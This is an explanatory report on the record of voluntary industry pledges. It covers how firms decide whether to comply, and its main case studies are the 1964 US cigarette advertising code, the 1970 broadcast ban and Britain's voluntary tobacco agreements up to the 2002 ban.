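# The track record of voluntary industry pledges on climate, tobacco and antibiotic use

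## What a voluntary pledge is and how to tell whether it was kept

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or an industry to change its conduct beyond what the law requires at the time. Cigarette makers have promised to limit their advertising, large emitters to cut greenhouse gases, and farmers, food companies and drug makers to be more careful with antibiotics. Governments often welcome such promises because an agency can usually start a voluntary programme without asking a legislature for a new law. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) estimates that there are perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* called their environmental effectiveness "often questionable".

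In this report, verification means that someone other than the pledging company checks whether the pledge was kept. A backstop is a binding rule or sanction that takes effect if the pledge fails, or a credible threat of one.

### Three kinds of pledge

The simplest kind of voluntary pledge is a promise by a single company. The company picks the target, the deadline and the definition of success, and nobody outside it has a duty to check the result. The Finnish airline Finnair, for instance, set an emissions target for 2020.

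In an industry code, competing firms agree on common rules, usually through a trade association. Examples include the American cigarette makers' advertising code of 1964 and Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984, during a period of major chemical accidents in Canada and abroad. Codes with the same name can differ greatly. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) compares the Canadian version of Responsible Care with the French one. Canadian firms feared new laws and local protest, and from 1993 they let teams of four, including two people from outside the industry, assess each plant. French firms adopted their charter in 1990, when there had been no recent disaster and no new law was expected. They reported on their own performance, and their codes of practice were only recommendations.

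A negotiated agreement has the government as a party. Officials and industry settle the target together, and the government usually undertakes not to bring in a law or tax as long as the industry delivers. Some of these agreements are contracts that a court can enforce, but most are not: in figures that Börkey and Lévêque reproduce, 90 percent of Dutch agreements were binding and 2 percent of German ones. (There is also a hybrid, in which a government agency writes the terms alone and invites any firm to sign up.)

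### Why slow harms invite pledges

Smoking kills through diseases that take decades to develop, and nobody can trace a particular death to a particular advertisement. That let cigarette makers answer criticism with promises about how they would sell their product. But a company that restrained its advertising alone risked losing smokers to other brands. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), an article in the magazine Regulation, describes how smaller firms once used blunt health claims to take business from larger ones, even when the claims hurt the whole industry. A shared code can end this kind of competition, but it can also save its members money, which is a reason to examine who benefits from it.

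Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere over many years, and each firm adds very little to the total. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Together these companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tons that year, about 5 percent of the world's emissions, so the average company accounted for roughly one part in 20,000 of the world total. A steelmaker that pays for a cleaner process bears the whole cost, shares the benefit with everyone on earth, and may lose orders to a cheaper rival. Climate pledges also differ in which emissions they cover. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, scope 2 from the energy it buys, and scope 3 from its suppliers and the use of its products.

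The harm from antibiotic use is antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, which spreads as people and animals take the drugs. Growth promotion means feeding antibiotics to healthy animals so that they gain weight faster. Choices, a magazine on farm and food issues, traces it to research from 1946 and 1950. The greatest worry is over medically important antibiotics, which are animal drugs from classes that doctors also prescribe to people. No single flock makes a visible difference to resistance. The farmer's gain is also small, but it is immediate. *Restrictions On Antibiotic Use For Production Purposes In U.S. Hogs And Broilers* puts it at 1 to 3 percent in productivity. A farmer who gives up growth promotion while the neighbours continue has higher costs and sells at the same price.

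### Why firms pledge

The strongest motive for a voluntary pledge is probably to forestall legislation. In a European Commission survey cited in Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, about two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of a voluntary agreement. In the model in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the amount of pollution a firm agrees to cut depends on how likely legislation is. Pledges can hold off legislation for a long time. Hiilamo and Glantz, cited in Buse, Tanaka and Hawkes's *Healthy people and healthy profits?* (2017), found that countries that had avoided voluntary labelling deals with tobacco companies in the early 1990s were more likely to adopt strong mandatory warnings on cigarette packets later.

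Firms also pledge to please buyers or to stand out from competitors. Some promise things that save them money anyway, such as using less energy. Others want to bind their rivals, so that everybody bears the same cost at once. Taking part in policymaking also has its own value. *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors in food policy partnerships* (Knai, Chavez-Ugalde and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies that join government partnerships on food can improve their brand image, obtain privileged information and present themselves as legitimate policymakers.

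A firm's motive for making a pledge affects how much the pledge achieves. A firm that saves money by complying needs little policing, but it would probably have made the change without any pledge. If the firm is trying to prevent a law, it has reason to comply only while the law remains a threat.

### When a firm keeps its word

The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual way of thinking about this. In *Crime and Punishment*, he assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected gain exceeds what the person could get by doing something else. For a pledge the condition is that a firm complies when

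cost of complying ≤ benefit of complying + (chance of detection × penalty).

The benefit here includes only what the firm would lose by not complying. It excludes praise for the announcement, which the firm receives whether or not it complies.

Suppose a poultry company has promised to stop using antibiotics to promote growth (all the numbers here are invented). Stopping costs it $10 million a year but brings in an extra $6 million from buyers who want such chicken. If the company cheats, there is a 20 percent chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $15 million in lost contracts. Keeping the promise therefore brings in $6 million and avoids an expected loss of $3 million (0.2 × 15). The total of $9 million is less than the $10 million cost, so the company cheats. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 40 percent, the total becomes $12 million and the company complies.

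Now a rival that made the same promise goes back to using antibiotics, cuts its prices and takes $3 million a year from the company for as long as the company keeps its promise. Complying then costs the company $13 million and cheating costs it $12 million, so it cheats too, even though its own inspections have not changed. If $2 million of the original benefit came from keeping a law away, and the rival's cheating brings the law in regardless, the benefit drops to $4 million and inspectors would need a 60 percent chance of catching the company to make it comply.

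A rival's defection doesn't always lead a firm to abandon its own pledge. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) model an industry of two identical firms, each earning 100 − (10 − *e*)², where *e* is its emissions. Without regulation, each emits 10 units and earns $100. The government wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't meet this target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and keep $64. If both cut voluntarily, each also emits 8 units but keeps $96. If only one cuts, it has to reduce its emissions to 6 units to meet the target, but it still keeps $84, more than it would under the tax.

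| One firm's profit | Rival cuts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cuts | $96 | $84 |
| Firm refuses | $100 | $64 |

If the rival refuses, the firm still does better by cutting alone ($84) than by letting the tax come ($64). One firm therefore makes all the cuts, the other avoids the tax without cutting, and the industry meets its target. But this result depends heavily on the threat of the tax and on a modest target. With a target of 12 units, the firm keeps $36 whether it cuts alone or pays the tax, so it has no particular reason to cut.

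Dawson and Segerson also assume that a firm that joins keeps its agreement. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, drop that assumption and have the members pay for an inspector. To stop cheating, the chance of an audit times the fine per excess ton must at least match the profit from emitting one more ton. In their model, the required chance of an audit is *nt*/*sf*, where *n* is the number of firms in the industry, *s* the number that joined, *t* the threatened tax and *f* the fine. With ten firms, a $4 tax and a $20 fine, each member must face a 20 percent chance of an audit if all ten join, and 40 percent if only five do. The chance must be higher with fewer members because each has to cut its emissions more and so has more to gain by cheating.

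Actual pledges mostly fall far short of this. Harrison reports that of 137 voluntary agreements the European Commission studied in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require monitoring at all. The Canadian chemical association could expel members that broke its code, but by 1998 it had never done so. Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies for companies that missed their 2020 climate targets, even though announcing the targets had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings. With detection unlikely and the penalty close to zero, whether a company keeps its pledge depends almost entirely on whether compliance pays for itself.

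### Five outcomes

A pledge can end in several ways, and "broken" is too crude a word for most of them.

- Kept: the company did what it promised, by the deadline and under the original definitions.
- Kept on paper only: the reported figure reaches the target, but the company's conduct has changed much less than the figure implies. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, discuss a close relative, "symbolic cooperation", in which firms sign an agreement and do little.
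- Diluted: the company weakened the target, scope, deadline or definitions after making the promise.
- Abandoned: the company openly withdrew the promise.
- Disappeared: the deadline came and the company never reported the result.

When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target it had set for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had by then set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero (when removals from the atmosphere balance the remaining emissions) by 2045. Jiang and colleagues classify 320 of their 1,041 companies as having targets that disappeared in this way. They suspect that some of these firms quietly dropped targets they expected to miss and others moved on to more ambitious ones, so a disappeared target is not proof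 of failure. A company can also miss its target and report that it did, which is more honest than several of the outcomes above.

The wording of the promise decides a good deal of this. In 1996 the French aluminium maker Péchiney agreed to cut its energy-related carbon dioxide per unit of output by 19 percent between 1990 and 2000. It expected output to grow by 30 percent. Its total carbon dioxide would therefore rise slightly even if it kept its word. (It also promised a steep cut in another, far stronger greenhouse gas, and on its own projections its overall warming effect would still fall by about a third.)

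### Whether the pledge caused the change

An auditor can confirm that a company reached its target, but this doesn't show that the pledge had any effect. To show that, one would have to compare the result with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the pledge, which nobody can observe directly.

Sometimes the target is so easy that ordinary progress would reach it. In 1996, German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20 percent by 2005, measured against a baseline year of 1990. Critics cited by Börkey and Lévêque calculated that the agreement implied an improvement of 1.2 percent a year. Energy efficiency had improved by 1.8 percent a year between 1970 and 1993, so German industry could have kept its promise even if progress had slowed.

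The American 33/50 programme shows how far a headline figure can overstate a pledge's effect. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their discharges of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. By 1995 discharges were down 55 percent, and the agency counted the programme as a success. Harrison re-examined the figure. The baseline was 1988, three years before the programme began, and more than a quarter of the reduction came before the launch. Measured from 1990, discharges fell 47 percent, and participants' cuts accounted for 32 percent of 1990 discharges. But non-participants cut their own discharges by 36 percent over those years, against 55 percent for participants, so participants might have made most of their cuts anyway. Their additional reduction comes to 11 percent of 1990 discharges.

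Harrison thinks even the 11 percent is probably too high, because firms already planning to cut had the most reason to sign up and take the credit. Legal restrictions also contributed. Two of the 17 chemicals accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990, and governments were already restricting both under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Coglianese and Nash cite an estimate by Khanna and Damon that participation cut toxic releases by about 28 percent in the first three years. They also cite a later analysis by Gamper-Rabindran, which found no gains in the chemical industry once those two substances were left out.

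Comparing participants with non-participants can also understate what 33/50 achieved, because some firms that stayed out may have cut their discharges after taking the programme as a sign that regulation was coming. Harrison doesn't rule this out, but thinks it less likely than the simpler explanation, since discharges were already falling steeply before 1991.

An even harder comparison is with the law the government might have passed instead. The German pledge covered about 70 percent of industrial energy use. After industry made the pledge, the federal government announced that it would not go ahead with a planned ordinance on waste heat, which would have covered all industrial energy use.

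## An industry that polices itself: the US Cigarette Advertising Code of 1964

American cigarette makers adopted their advertising code while the government was preparing a rule they wanted to stop. On January 11, 1964, a committee headed by the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking was hazardous enough to warrant remedial action. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed to require a health warning on every pack and in every advertisement. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis by a man who had worked in advertising, follows the companies' response.

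Of the FTC's proposals, the cigarette companies most feared a compulsory warning in advertisements. The chairman of R. J. Reynolds said it would "subvert the purpose of advertising". At hearings in March, the companies argued that only Congress could impose such a rule, and their lawyers told the FTC that they had been working on a code of their own. The FTC had itself suggested a voluntary code, though only for advertising that appealed to the young, and British manufacturers already had one.

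Agreements among competitors about how to sell can break antitrust law, so a lawyer for the industry sounded out the Justice Department. According to Pontius, the companies went ahead without an immediate answer, but TIME reported in May 1964 that they had first obtained immunity. Nine manufacturers announced the code around the start of that month. Shipments had dropped to 29 billion cigarettes in February, but TIME's *Tobacco* gives 44 billion for April, almost 5 percent more than a year earlier. By then the companies were probably more worried about regulation than about lost customers.

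### What the code required

The code kept cigarette advertising out of college media, comic books, and any programme or publication "directed primarily to persons under twenty-one years of age". It also banned commercials immediately before or after such programmes. Companies could not hand out samples on campuses or to anyone under 21. Models had to be at least 25 and look it, and athletes could not appear as smokers. No advertisement could represent smoking as "essential to social prominence, distinction, success, or sexual attraction", but this wording still allowed advertisements to associate smoking with all four.

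An administrator had to approve any health claim, and could accept it if sound scientific data supported it, attach a disclaimer, or decide that the claim was immaterial. Similar conditions applied to statements about tar, nicotine or anything else in the smoke. The code did not require companies to issue any warnings.

The code's enforcement provisions were unusually strong for a voluntary pledge. Companies had to submit every advertisement in advance, from television commercials to matchbooks, and the administrator's decision was final. Neither he nor his staff could work for a tobacco company or own shares in one. Only the administrator could bring a case under the code. After a hearing, he could charge a violator up to $100,000 for each violation and make the violation public. The code calls this payment "liquidated damages", meaning a sum that the parties to a contract fix in advance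 in case one of them breaks it.

In June the companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey. He made a promising start. He met the FTC and the Surgeon General before meeting the companies, said he would judge the total impression of an advertisement, and wondered aloud whether advertisements should show only the pack. His guidelines barred companies from putting descriptive words such as "Micronite" in front of "filter", and from implying that a brand contributed to well-being or romance. Shortly before the code took effect on January 1, 1965, Meyner said he was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day and had demanded changes in most of the advertisements he saw.

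### What changed in the advertisements

Pontius compared advertisements from late 1964 with those from early 1965. Those for Pall Mall, Chesterfield and Lucky Strike had changed little or not at all. Viceroy's no longer mentioned a "Deep-Weave" filter, and Philip Morris Multifilter had become Philip Morris Filter. Newport's now claimed that the cigarette tasted fresher, where they had previously claimed that it smoked fresher.

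A Camel television commercial shows how little a company might have to change to win approval. In the original, men in a weather plane fought through a hurricane and then lit up, while an announcer dwelt on the danger. The approved version used the same pictures, but the announcer treated the flight as routine. Advertising people told Pontius that the new recording cost about $400, at a time when a single brand's yearly advertising budget ran from $1 million to $10 million. Pontius concluded that Meyner, despite what he had said about total impressions, had ended up editing words.

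This comparison probably understates the change, because several companies had changed their advertising before the code took effect. Between January and October 1964, Chesterfield replaced its rock climbers with portraits of people such as a potter and a farmer, and Winston replaced a young couple on a skiing date with an older pair watching home movies. But it is hard to credit the code with all the early changes. In May 1964, an executive at an agency with a cigarette account said his firm had been following the code's provisions for eight months, a period that began before the Surgeon General's report.

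Pontius also judged the advertisements alone and knew their dates. But the FTC reached much the same conclusion. Its chairman told the Senate in 1965 that the code had brought "no material improvements", and when the FTC reviewed advertisements from 1967 and early 1968, it found the same themes as in 1964: smoking is satisfying, is associated with desirable things, and is fairly safe. The FTC was hardly neutral, since the companies had adopted the code to block its rule, but the advertisements it described were public.

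### Who counted as a young audience

The weakest part of the code was the phrase "directed primarily", because the text gives no audience share at which a programme becomes off limits. Meyner reviewed the content of advertisements before they ran, but he told the trade press that he made no checks of audiences and relied on the manufacturers' judgment of which programmes appealed to people under 21.

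Even an honest reading of "primarily" allows cigarette advertising to reach many young people. Suppose the word means that more than half the audience is under 21. In an invented example, the code would forbid advertising on a children's show with 2 million viewers, 80 percent of them under 21, which would spare 1.6 million young people. It would allow advertising on a variety show with 20 million viewers, 40 percent of them under 21, which would reach 8 million young people.

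Figures in *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, suggest that cigarette commercials still reached many children and teenagers. Television cigarette commercials produced 13.3 billion exposures in January 1968 alone, counting each person in the audience for each commercial as one exposure. Children aged 2 to 11 accounted for more than 13 percent of exposures and teenagers for another 10 percent, so if those shares held in January, people under 18 received about 3 billion that month. Exposure rates had also risen over the previous year, by nearly 10 percent for teenagers and over 13 percent for younger children. Companies could have reached these young viewers without advertising during children's programmes.

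### Lorillard leaves, and nobody pays a fine

The code quickly helped the industry in Congress. In June 1964 the FTC had ordered warnings on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July 1965, but it postponed the order when a House committee chairman asked for time to legislate. Senators from tobacco states argued that the industry should have a chance to show what it could do with its code. In July 1965 Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on the side of the pack and barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until July 1969.

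The companies no longer faced an immediate threat that pushed them to keep the code, and the first one left after eight months. On March 25, 1966, the FTC told the companies that it no longer objected to factual statements of tar and nicotine content. Within days P. Lorillard resigned from the code, and the trade press reported that it was preparing a brand to compete on low tar. Meyner refused to follow the FTC's change of policy. In May the American Tobacco Company, which had taken the tar and nicotine figures off its Carlton packs to satisfy him, put them back and advertised them.

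The FTC economist Calfee (1985) explains in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* why this part of the code was so fragile. Smaller firms were still tempted to make health claims that hurt the whole industry, because a firm that does so shares the damage with its competitors but keeps the customers it wins from them.

Calfee also thinks that silence about tar was bad for smokers. From 1957 to 1960, while the FTC tolerated tar claims, average tar and nicotine in the cigarettes people bought fell by more than a third. Progress slowed after the FTC arranged a voluntary ban on such claims in 1960. On this view, the health provisions of the 1964 code protected the companies from one another. Calfee is persuasive about the incentives but less so about the benefit to smokers, because a lower machine reading doesn't necessarily mean proportionately less harm. Doron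 points out in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* that smokers of mild cigarettes may smoke more of them to get the same nicotine. It is therefore unclear whether Lorillard's exit harmed the public, even though it weakened the code.

Pontius follows the code into the spring of 1966 and records no $100,000 fines. The code also set no charge for resigning, so a company that wanted to run a forbidden campaign could leave, as Lorillard did, and owe nothing for what it did afterwards. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, reviewed the next three decades of advertising and found that companies regularly violated the code's main provisions "in the spirit and the letter". They also found that the industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting the code, and omitted it from the revised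 code it issued in 1990.

### The industry's defence

Richards and colleagues describe how the companies cited the code for more than thirty years as proof that they promoted tobacco responsibly. The claim had some basis at first, because the companies gave an outsider, Meyner, a veto over their advertising and let him use it. Testimonials from sports heroes ended, the models got older, and some of the blunter hints that filters were healthy disappeared. Companies also renamed products and abandoned campaigns to satisfy Meyner, which is evidence that the code was not a sham from the start.

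A broader defence was that cigarette advertising did not recruit smokers at all. A Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that television advertising had been meant mainly to move people from one brand to another. If so, the number of teenagers watching would matter much less. But *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a chapter in the monograph *The Role of the Media*, reports that fewer than 10 percent of American smokers changed brands in a year, which makes a person's first brand very valuable. The chapter quotes a Philip Morris researcher who wrote, in a 1981 report that tracked smokers as young as 12, that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer". In the late 1980s R. J. Reynolds built its Camel campaign around a cartoon camel. This evidence is too late to show that anyone cheated Meyner in 1965, but it undercuts the claim that the industry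 had no commercial interest in the young, and it comes from years in which companies were still citing the code.

Another argument against the defence is that the code helped to prevent earlier warnings in cigarette advertisements. These did not become compulsory until the early 1970s, more than five years after the date in the FTC's original order. The code was only partly to blame, because the companies had promised to fight the order in court and the FTC's own chairman admitted that it might not take effect for years.

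### Why the companies offered to leave the air

In 1967 the FCC ruled that a station carrying cigarette commercials must also give significant time to the case against smoking. It relied on the fairness doctrine, which obliged broadcasters to present both sides of a controversial issue. From 1968 to 1970 stations gave anti-smoking messages free airtime worth about $50 million a year, according to the estimate Doron uses. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6 percent a year in that period, compared with 1.6 percent a year for 1964 to 1970 as a whole.

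In February 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television, though it urged broadcasters to drop them voluntarily first. The cigarette industry spent more than 75 percent of its advertising money on broadcasting. Yet in July Joseph Cullman, speaking for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, offered the Senate a complete withdrawal by September 1970, or sooner if broadcasters would release the companies from their contracts. The companies turned down the broadcasters' earlier proposal to phase out the commercials over four years.

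A hypothetical example shows why cigarette companies might want to stop advertising on television, and why none of them stopped alone. Two equal firms each earn $100 million before spending $30 million on television advertising, which only moves smokers from one firm to the other. Each keeps $70 million if both advertise and $100 million if both stop. If only one stops, $40 million of profit moves to its rival along with the smokers, and the firm that stopped keeps only $60 million.

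| One firm's profit | Rival stays on air | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays on air | $70 million | $110 million |
| Firm leaves | $60 million | $100 million |

The firm earns $10 million more by staying, whatever its rival does. So both stay and earn $70 million each, though each would earn $100 million if both left. In Dawson and Segerson's pollution game, a firm would rather make the cuts alone than face the tax. Here no firm will leave first, so the industry needs a way to bind every firm at once. In 1968 the brokers Smith, Barney estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60 percent at Lorillard and at Liggett and Myers.

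The companies could have bound themselves to the withdrawal through a private pact, but that might have counted as collusion under antitrust law, so Cullman made his offer conditional on an exemption from Congress. (Companies in climate alliances would face antitrust threats decades later.) A company could also have resigned from a pact, as Lorillard had from the code. A statute solved both problems, because companies could not resign from it and needed no exemption to obey it. It also bound newcomers, and a new brand without national television would struggle to reach smokers who already had a favourite.

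President Nixon signed the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising on April 1, 1970. According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, the bill also strengthened the warning on packs, but it kept the states from regulating cigarette advertising and made the FTC wait until July 1971 before requiring warnings in it. The broadcasters, who stood to lose about $220 million a year, won one extra day, January 1, 1971, to sell commercials during the New Year's football games. After the last cigarette commercials ran that day, stations no longer had to air anti-smoking messages, which became much rarer.

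Doron's argument that the industry designed this outcome seems too strong. The offer came five months after the FCC had proposed a ban, and as late as April 1969 legislators from tobacco states were sponsoring bills that would have permanently kept regulators away from cigarette advertising. The companies more likely saw a ban coming and arranged to get it on the best terms available. Doron has better evidence that they profited. They spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5 percent a year over the next five years. The contrast with the earlier decline is less sharp than it looks, however, because the decline was in cigarettes per person and the rise was in total sales, which also grow with the population.

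### Where the money went

The savings on advertising did not last. The Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) divides the industry's marketing budget into advertising (such as magazine pages and billboards) and promotion (such as coupons, gifts and payments to shops). Advertising's share of the total fell from 82 percent in 1970 to 67 percent in 1980, 21 percent in 1990 and 17 percent in 1991.

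Most of that shift came after 1980, so the broadcast ban cannot have been its only cause. In the first few years after the ban, much of the money went into print, and newspapers still accounted for 24.5 percent of the budget in 1980. The companies later expanded promotion without cutting advertising. Total marketing spending rose from $1.22 billion in 1980 to $4.65 billion in 1991. Applying the shares to these totals gives about $0.8 billion for advertising in both years, while promotion grew from about $0.4 billion to almost $3.9 billion.

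In 1991, coupons and offers such as two packs for the price of one were the largest item, at 40 percent of the budget. These probably appeal most to people with little money, including most teenagers. Another 25 percent went on payments to retailers and wholesalers, partly for shelf space. Companies also gave away branded caps and T-shirts, and in a 1992 Gallup survey half of adolescent smokers and a quarter of adolescent non-smokers owned at least one such item. Price has since become the main tool. The American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control* cites an FTC figure of $8.0 billion for advertising and promotion in 2022, much of it discounts to retailers.

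Cigarette brands even got back on television by sponsoring motor races. The Marlboro logo was visible for 46 minutes of the 94-minute broadcast of the 1989 Marlboro Grand Prix.

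## Codes offered in place of law: British tobacco agreements and the 2001 international standards

British cigarette makers also offered to restrain themselves when legislators were considering a law. They made their promises directly to ministers, who then had a reason to defend those promises, and the arrangement lasted three decades.

In 1962 the British tobacco companies agreed to follow an advertising code meant to make cigarettes look less glamorous. In 1965 the government used its powers over broadcasting to take cigarette commercials off television, but after that it relied mostly on requests. *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, a chronology by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), records that in 1966 the companies refused a request to give up their gift coupon schemes. In 1967 the health minister announced a law to ban the coupons and limit other advertising, but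 the government never brought one in.

### How the 1971 agreement got in the way of a bill

In early 1971 Sir Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP, had a bill before the House of Commons to require health warnings on tobacco products. A committee was due to start work on it on March 17. The day before, Sir Keith Joseph, the Secretary of State for Social Services, announced that the manufacturers had agreed to print "Smoking can damage your health" on cigarette packets and that advertisements would mention the warning, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament.

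The companies would start printing warnings at once, but only if they could be sure that nobody would impose different requirements later. Until then, passing the bill had looked like the way to get warnings onto packets. Joseph could now argue that it would delay them, because no company would reprint all its packets while Parliament might still change the wording. He said there was no case for legislation and asked Nabarro to withdraw the bill.

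Nabarro replied that the agreement had no contractual force, and Joseph answered that the industry had pledged its word. Another MP, Laurie Pavitt, pointed out that the companies had been printing warnings on packets for the American market for years, so the printing problem could hardly be serious.

The text of the agreement, which Hansard printed in April, went well beyond warnings. Joseph told the companies that he did not expect to impose further health requirements on them before the end of 1972. If the government ever wanted more, it would first discuss with them whether a voluntary agreement could achieve it. This commitment probably mattered more to the companies than the wording on the packet, because it made negotiation the first response to every later proposal. In 1972 MPs voted 132 to 73 for a ban on cigarette advertising, but the agreement was then extended. Hansard records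 that in 1973 Joseph still thought statutory enforcement of the warnings neither necessary nor desirable.

### What the companies conceded, and when

The terms of the British tobacco agreements got stricter over time. *Global Tobacco Control* (Cairney, Studlar and Mamudu, 2012) lists the successive agreements, and ministers' statements in Hansard (1986, 1994) detail the later terms.

| Year | Main new terms |
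|---|---|
| 1971 | Warning on packets, with a reference to it in advertisements |
| 1972 | Warnings on brand advertisements at sports events |
| 1977 | Slightly stronger warning; no advertising of high-tar brands |
| 1980 | Larger warning; lower advertising spending |
| 1986 | Six specific warnings; no cinema advertising; poster spending held at 50 percent of its level in the year to March 1980, after inflation |
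| 1991 | Half of permanent shopfront signs to go within five years |
| 1994 | All permanent shopfront advertising to go by the end of 1996; poster spending down to 30 percent of the 1980 level; no posters within 200 metres of school entrances |

Some of these changes had a visible effect. In 1975 the companies let the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, take over their code on advertising content. The Marlboro cowboy and the Rothmans pilot disappeared from British advertising as soon as the ASA's stricter version took effect the next year.

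But the companies could also veto any measure, since the agreements needed their consent. In 1974 the health minister David Owen asked them to end coupon schemes and cinema advertising, among other things, and they rejected most of his requests. Cinema advertising lasted another twelve years. Cairney and colleagues report critics' argument that the companies gave up little in many of their concessions. They stopped advertising high-tar cigarettes when these were already losing market share, and a cap on spending favoured the firms with the best-known brands.

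The detailed rules also left gaps. From 1986 they barred cigarette advertisements from magazines with more than 200,000 female readers if a third or more of those readers were aged 15 to 24. A magazine with a million female readers could still carry the advertisements if 300,000 of them were in that age group.

### A committee with the industry on it

Until 1986 the health department itself checked whether the companies were keeping the agreement. That year's agreement created a monitoring committee, with equal numbers from government and the tobacco industry and an independent chairman. The chairman had to report annually, but Hansard shows that ministers could decide whether to publish the report, after consulting the industry's trade bodies.

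The committee's best evidence comes from 1995–96, when it hired independent consultants to check three promises: the removal of shopfront advertising, the ban on posters near schools, and the code on free samples. According to Hansard (1997), they found a high level of compliance with all three. Also in 1995–96, the public complained about 119 items, and the committee judged that 15 broke the agreement.

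The consultants' findings deserve some weight because anyone can check them by counting signs and measuring the distance from a poster to a school gate. The complaints are harder to interpret, since half the committee that judged them came from the industry. Outsiders had also found much worse compliance with an earlier rule. In 1994 the Labour MP Kevin Barron showed the Commons photographs by a London doctor who had found breaches at more than two thirds of the schools surveyed.

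Companies risked very little by breaking the agreement. When an MP asked in 1995 what the government was doing to counter tobacco advertising campaigns, the minister replied that a company found in breach "takes immediate remedial action" (Hansard, 1995). He mentioned no fine. If a company only has to take down a forbidden poster, it keeps whatever it gained while the poster was up, and more inspections do little to deter it.

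### Why ministers preferred it

Ministers said the system worked. In 1991 Stephen Dorrell, a health minister, called the evidence that a ban would reduce smoking "equivocal" and pointed out that the proportion of people who smoked had fallen from 45 percent in 1974 to 32 percent (Hansard 1991). But this fall also followed rising tobacco taxes and health campaigns. When Tom Sackville defended the agreements in 1994, he stressed that a packet cost about £2.50 in Britain and as little as 40p in some other European countries.

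Sackville had a better argument about wording. He said that a company facing a statute looks for ways around its letter, while a company that has made an agreement must also respect its spirit and knows the consequences if it does not. This could be true when the regulator has a credible threat. But in the same exchange he said the government had no wish to ban tobacco advertising, so the companies had no reason to fear a ban, the most obvious consequence.

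Roger Sims, a Conservative MP, asked why the government was restricting advertising if it had no effect on smoking, and why it allowed any advertising if it did have an effect. Sackville replied that it was wrong to ban advertising for a legal product. Sackville had announced the new agreement on the day Barron's bill to ban tobacco advertising ran out of time in the Commons. Joseph had similarly made his announcement the day before Nabarro's committee met.

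### What the advertising agencies wrote

In 1999 the Commons Health Committee used its legal powers to demand documents from five advertising agencies that worked for tobacco companies. Hastings and MacFadyen (2000), in *A day in the life of an advertising man*, reviewed the 16 boxes the committee received. They concluded that the companies advertised to increase smoking as well as to win customers from one another, and that voluntary agreements "simply do not work". They had advised the committee on what to request, and could not tell how much of it the agencies had handed over.

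Devlin, Eadie and Angus (2003) quote the documents at length in *Tobacco Marketing and Young People*. In a 1997 brief for Benson & Hedges, an agency asked for characters "as young as we can push them with the ASA", to appeal to people aged 20 to 25. In another document, the same agency wrote that the brand's future depended on "continuing recruitment of younger smokers", which is hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that it only wanted adults to switch brands. *Low Tar*, a companion analysis, found strategies to make low-tar brands seem stylish and "sexier", although the code forbade such associations.

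The documents also show the ASA rejecting advertisements, including one because it might appeal to children. In its note on that meeting, the advertising agency offered to "have a go at fighting this one". The system stopped some of the worst ideas, as Meyner had done in America, but the agencies treated its rules as a starting point for negotiation.

The evidence varies in strength. Devlin and colleagues cite a 1999 presentation describing postcards for Lucky Strike as "Pushing limits of voluntary code", but the agency seems to have been commenting on a competitor's campaign. They also object to market research that included 15-year-olds, though some of that research came from a standard survey that many advertising agencies bought. The briefs about younger smokers are more damaging because the agencies wrote them for their own clients.

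### The ban

The Health Committee recommended a tobacco regulator in June 2000. Its chairman said, "Tobacco industries have run rings around governments for years" (Silvert, 2000, *MPs want a tobacco regulatory authority*). Labour had come to office in 1997 committed to banning tobacco advertising, but spent almost four years pursuing a ban through the European Union and the courts. Parliament passed the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act in 2002. According to ASH's *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion*, the Act ended print and billboard advertising first, then direct marketing and sponsorship, and finally sponsorship of global events such as Formula One in 2005.

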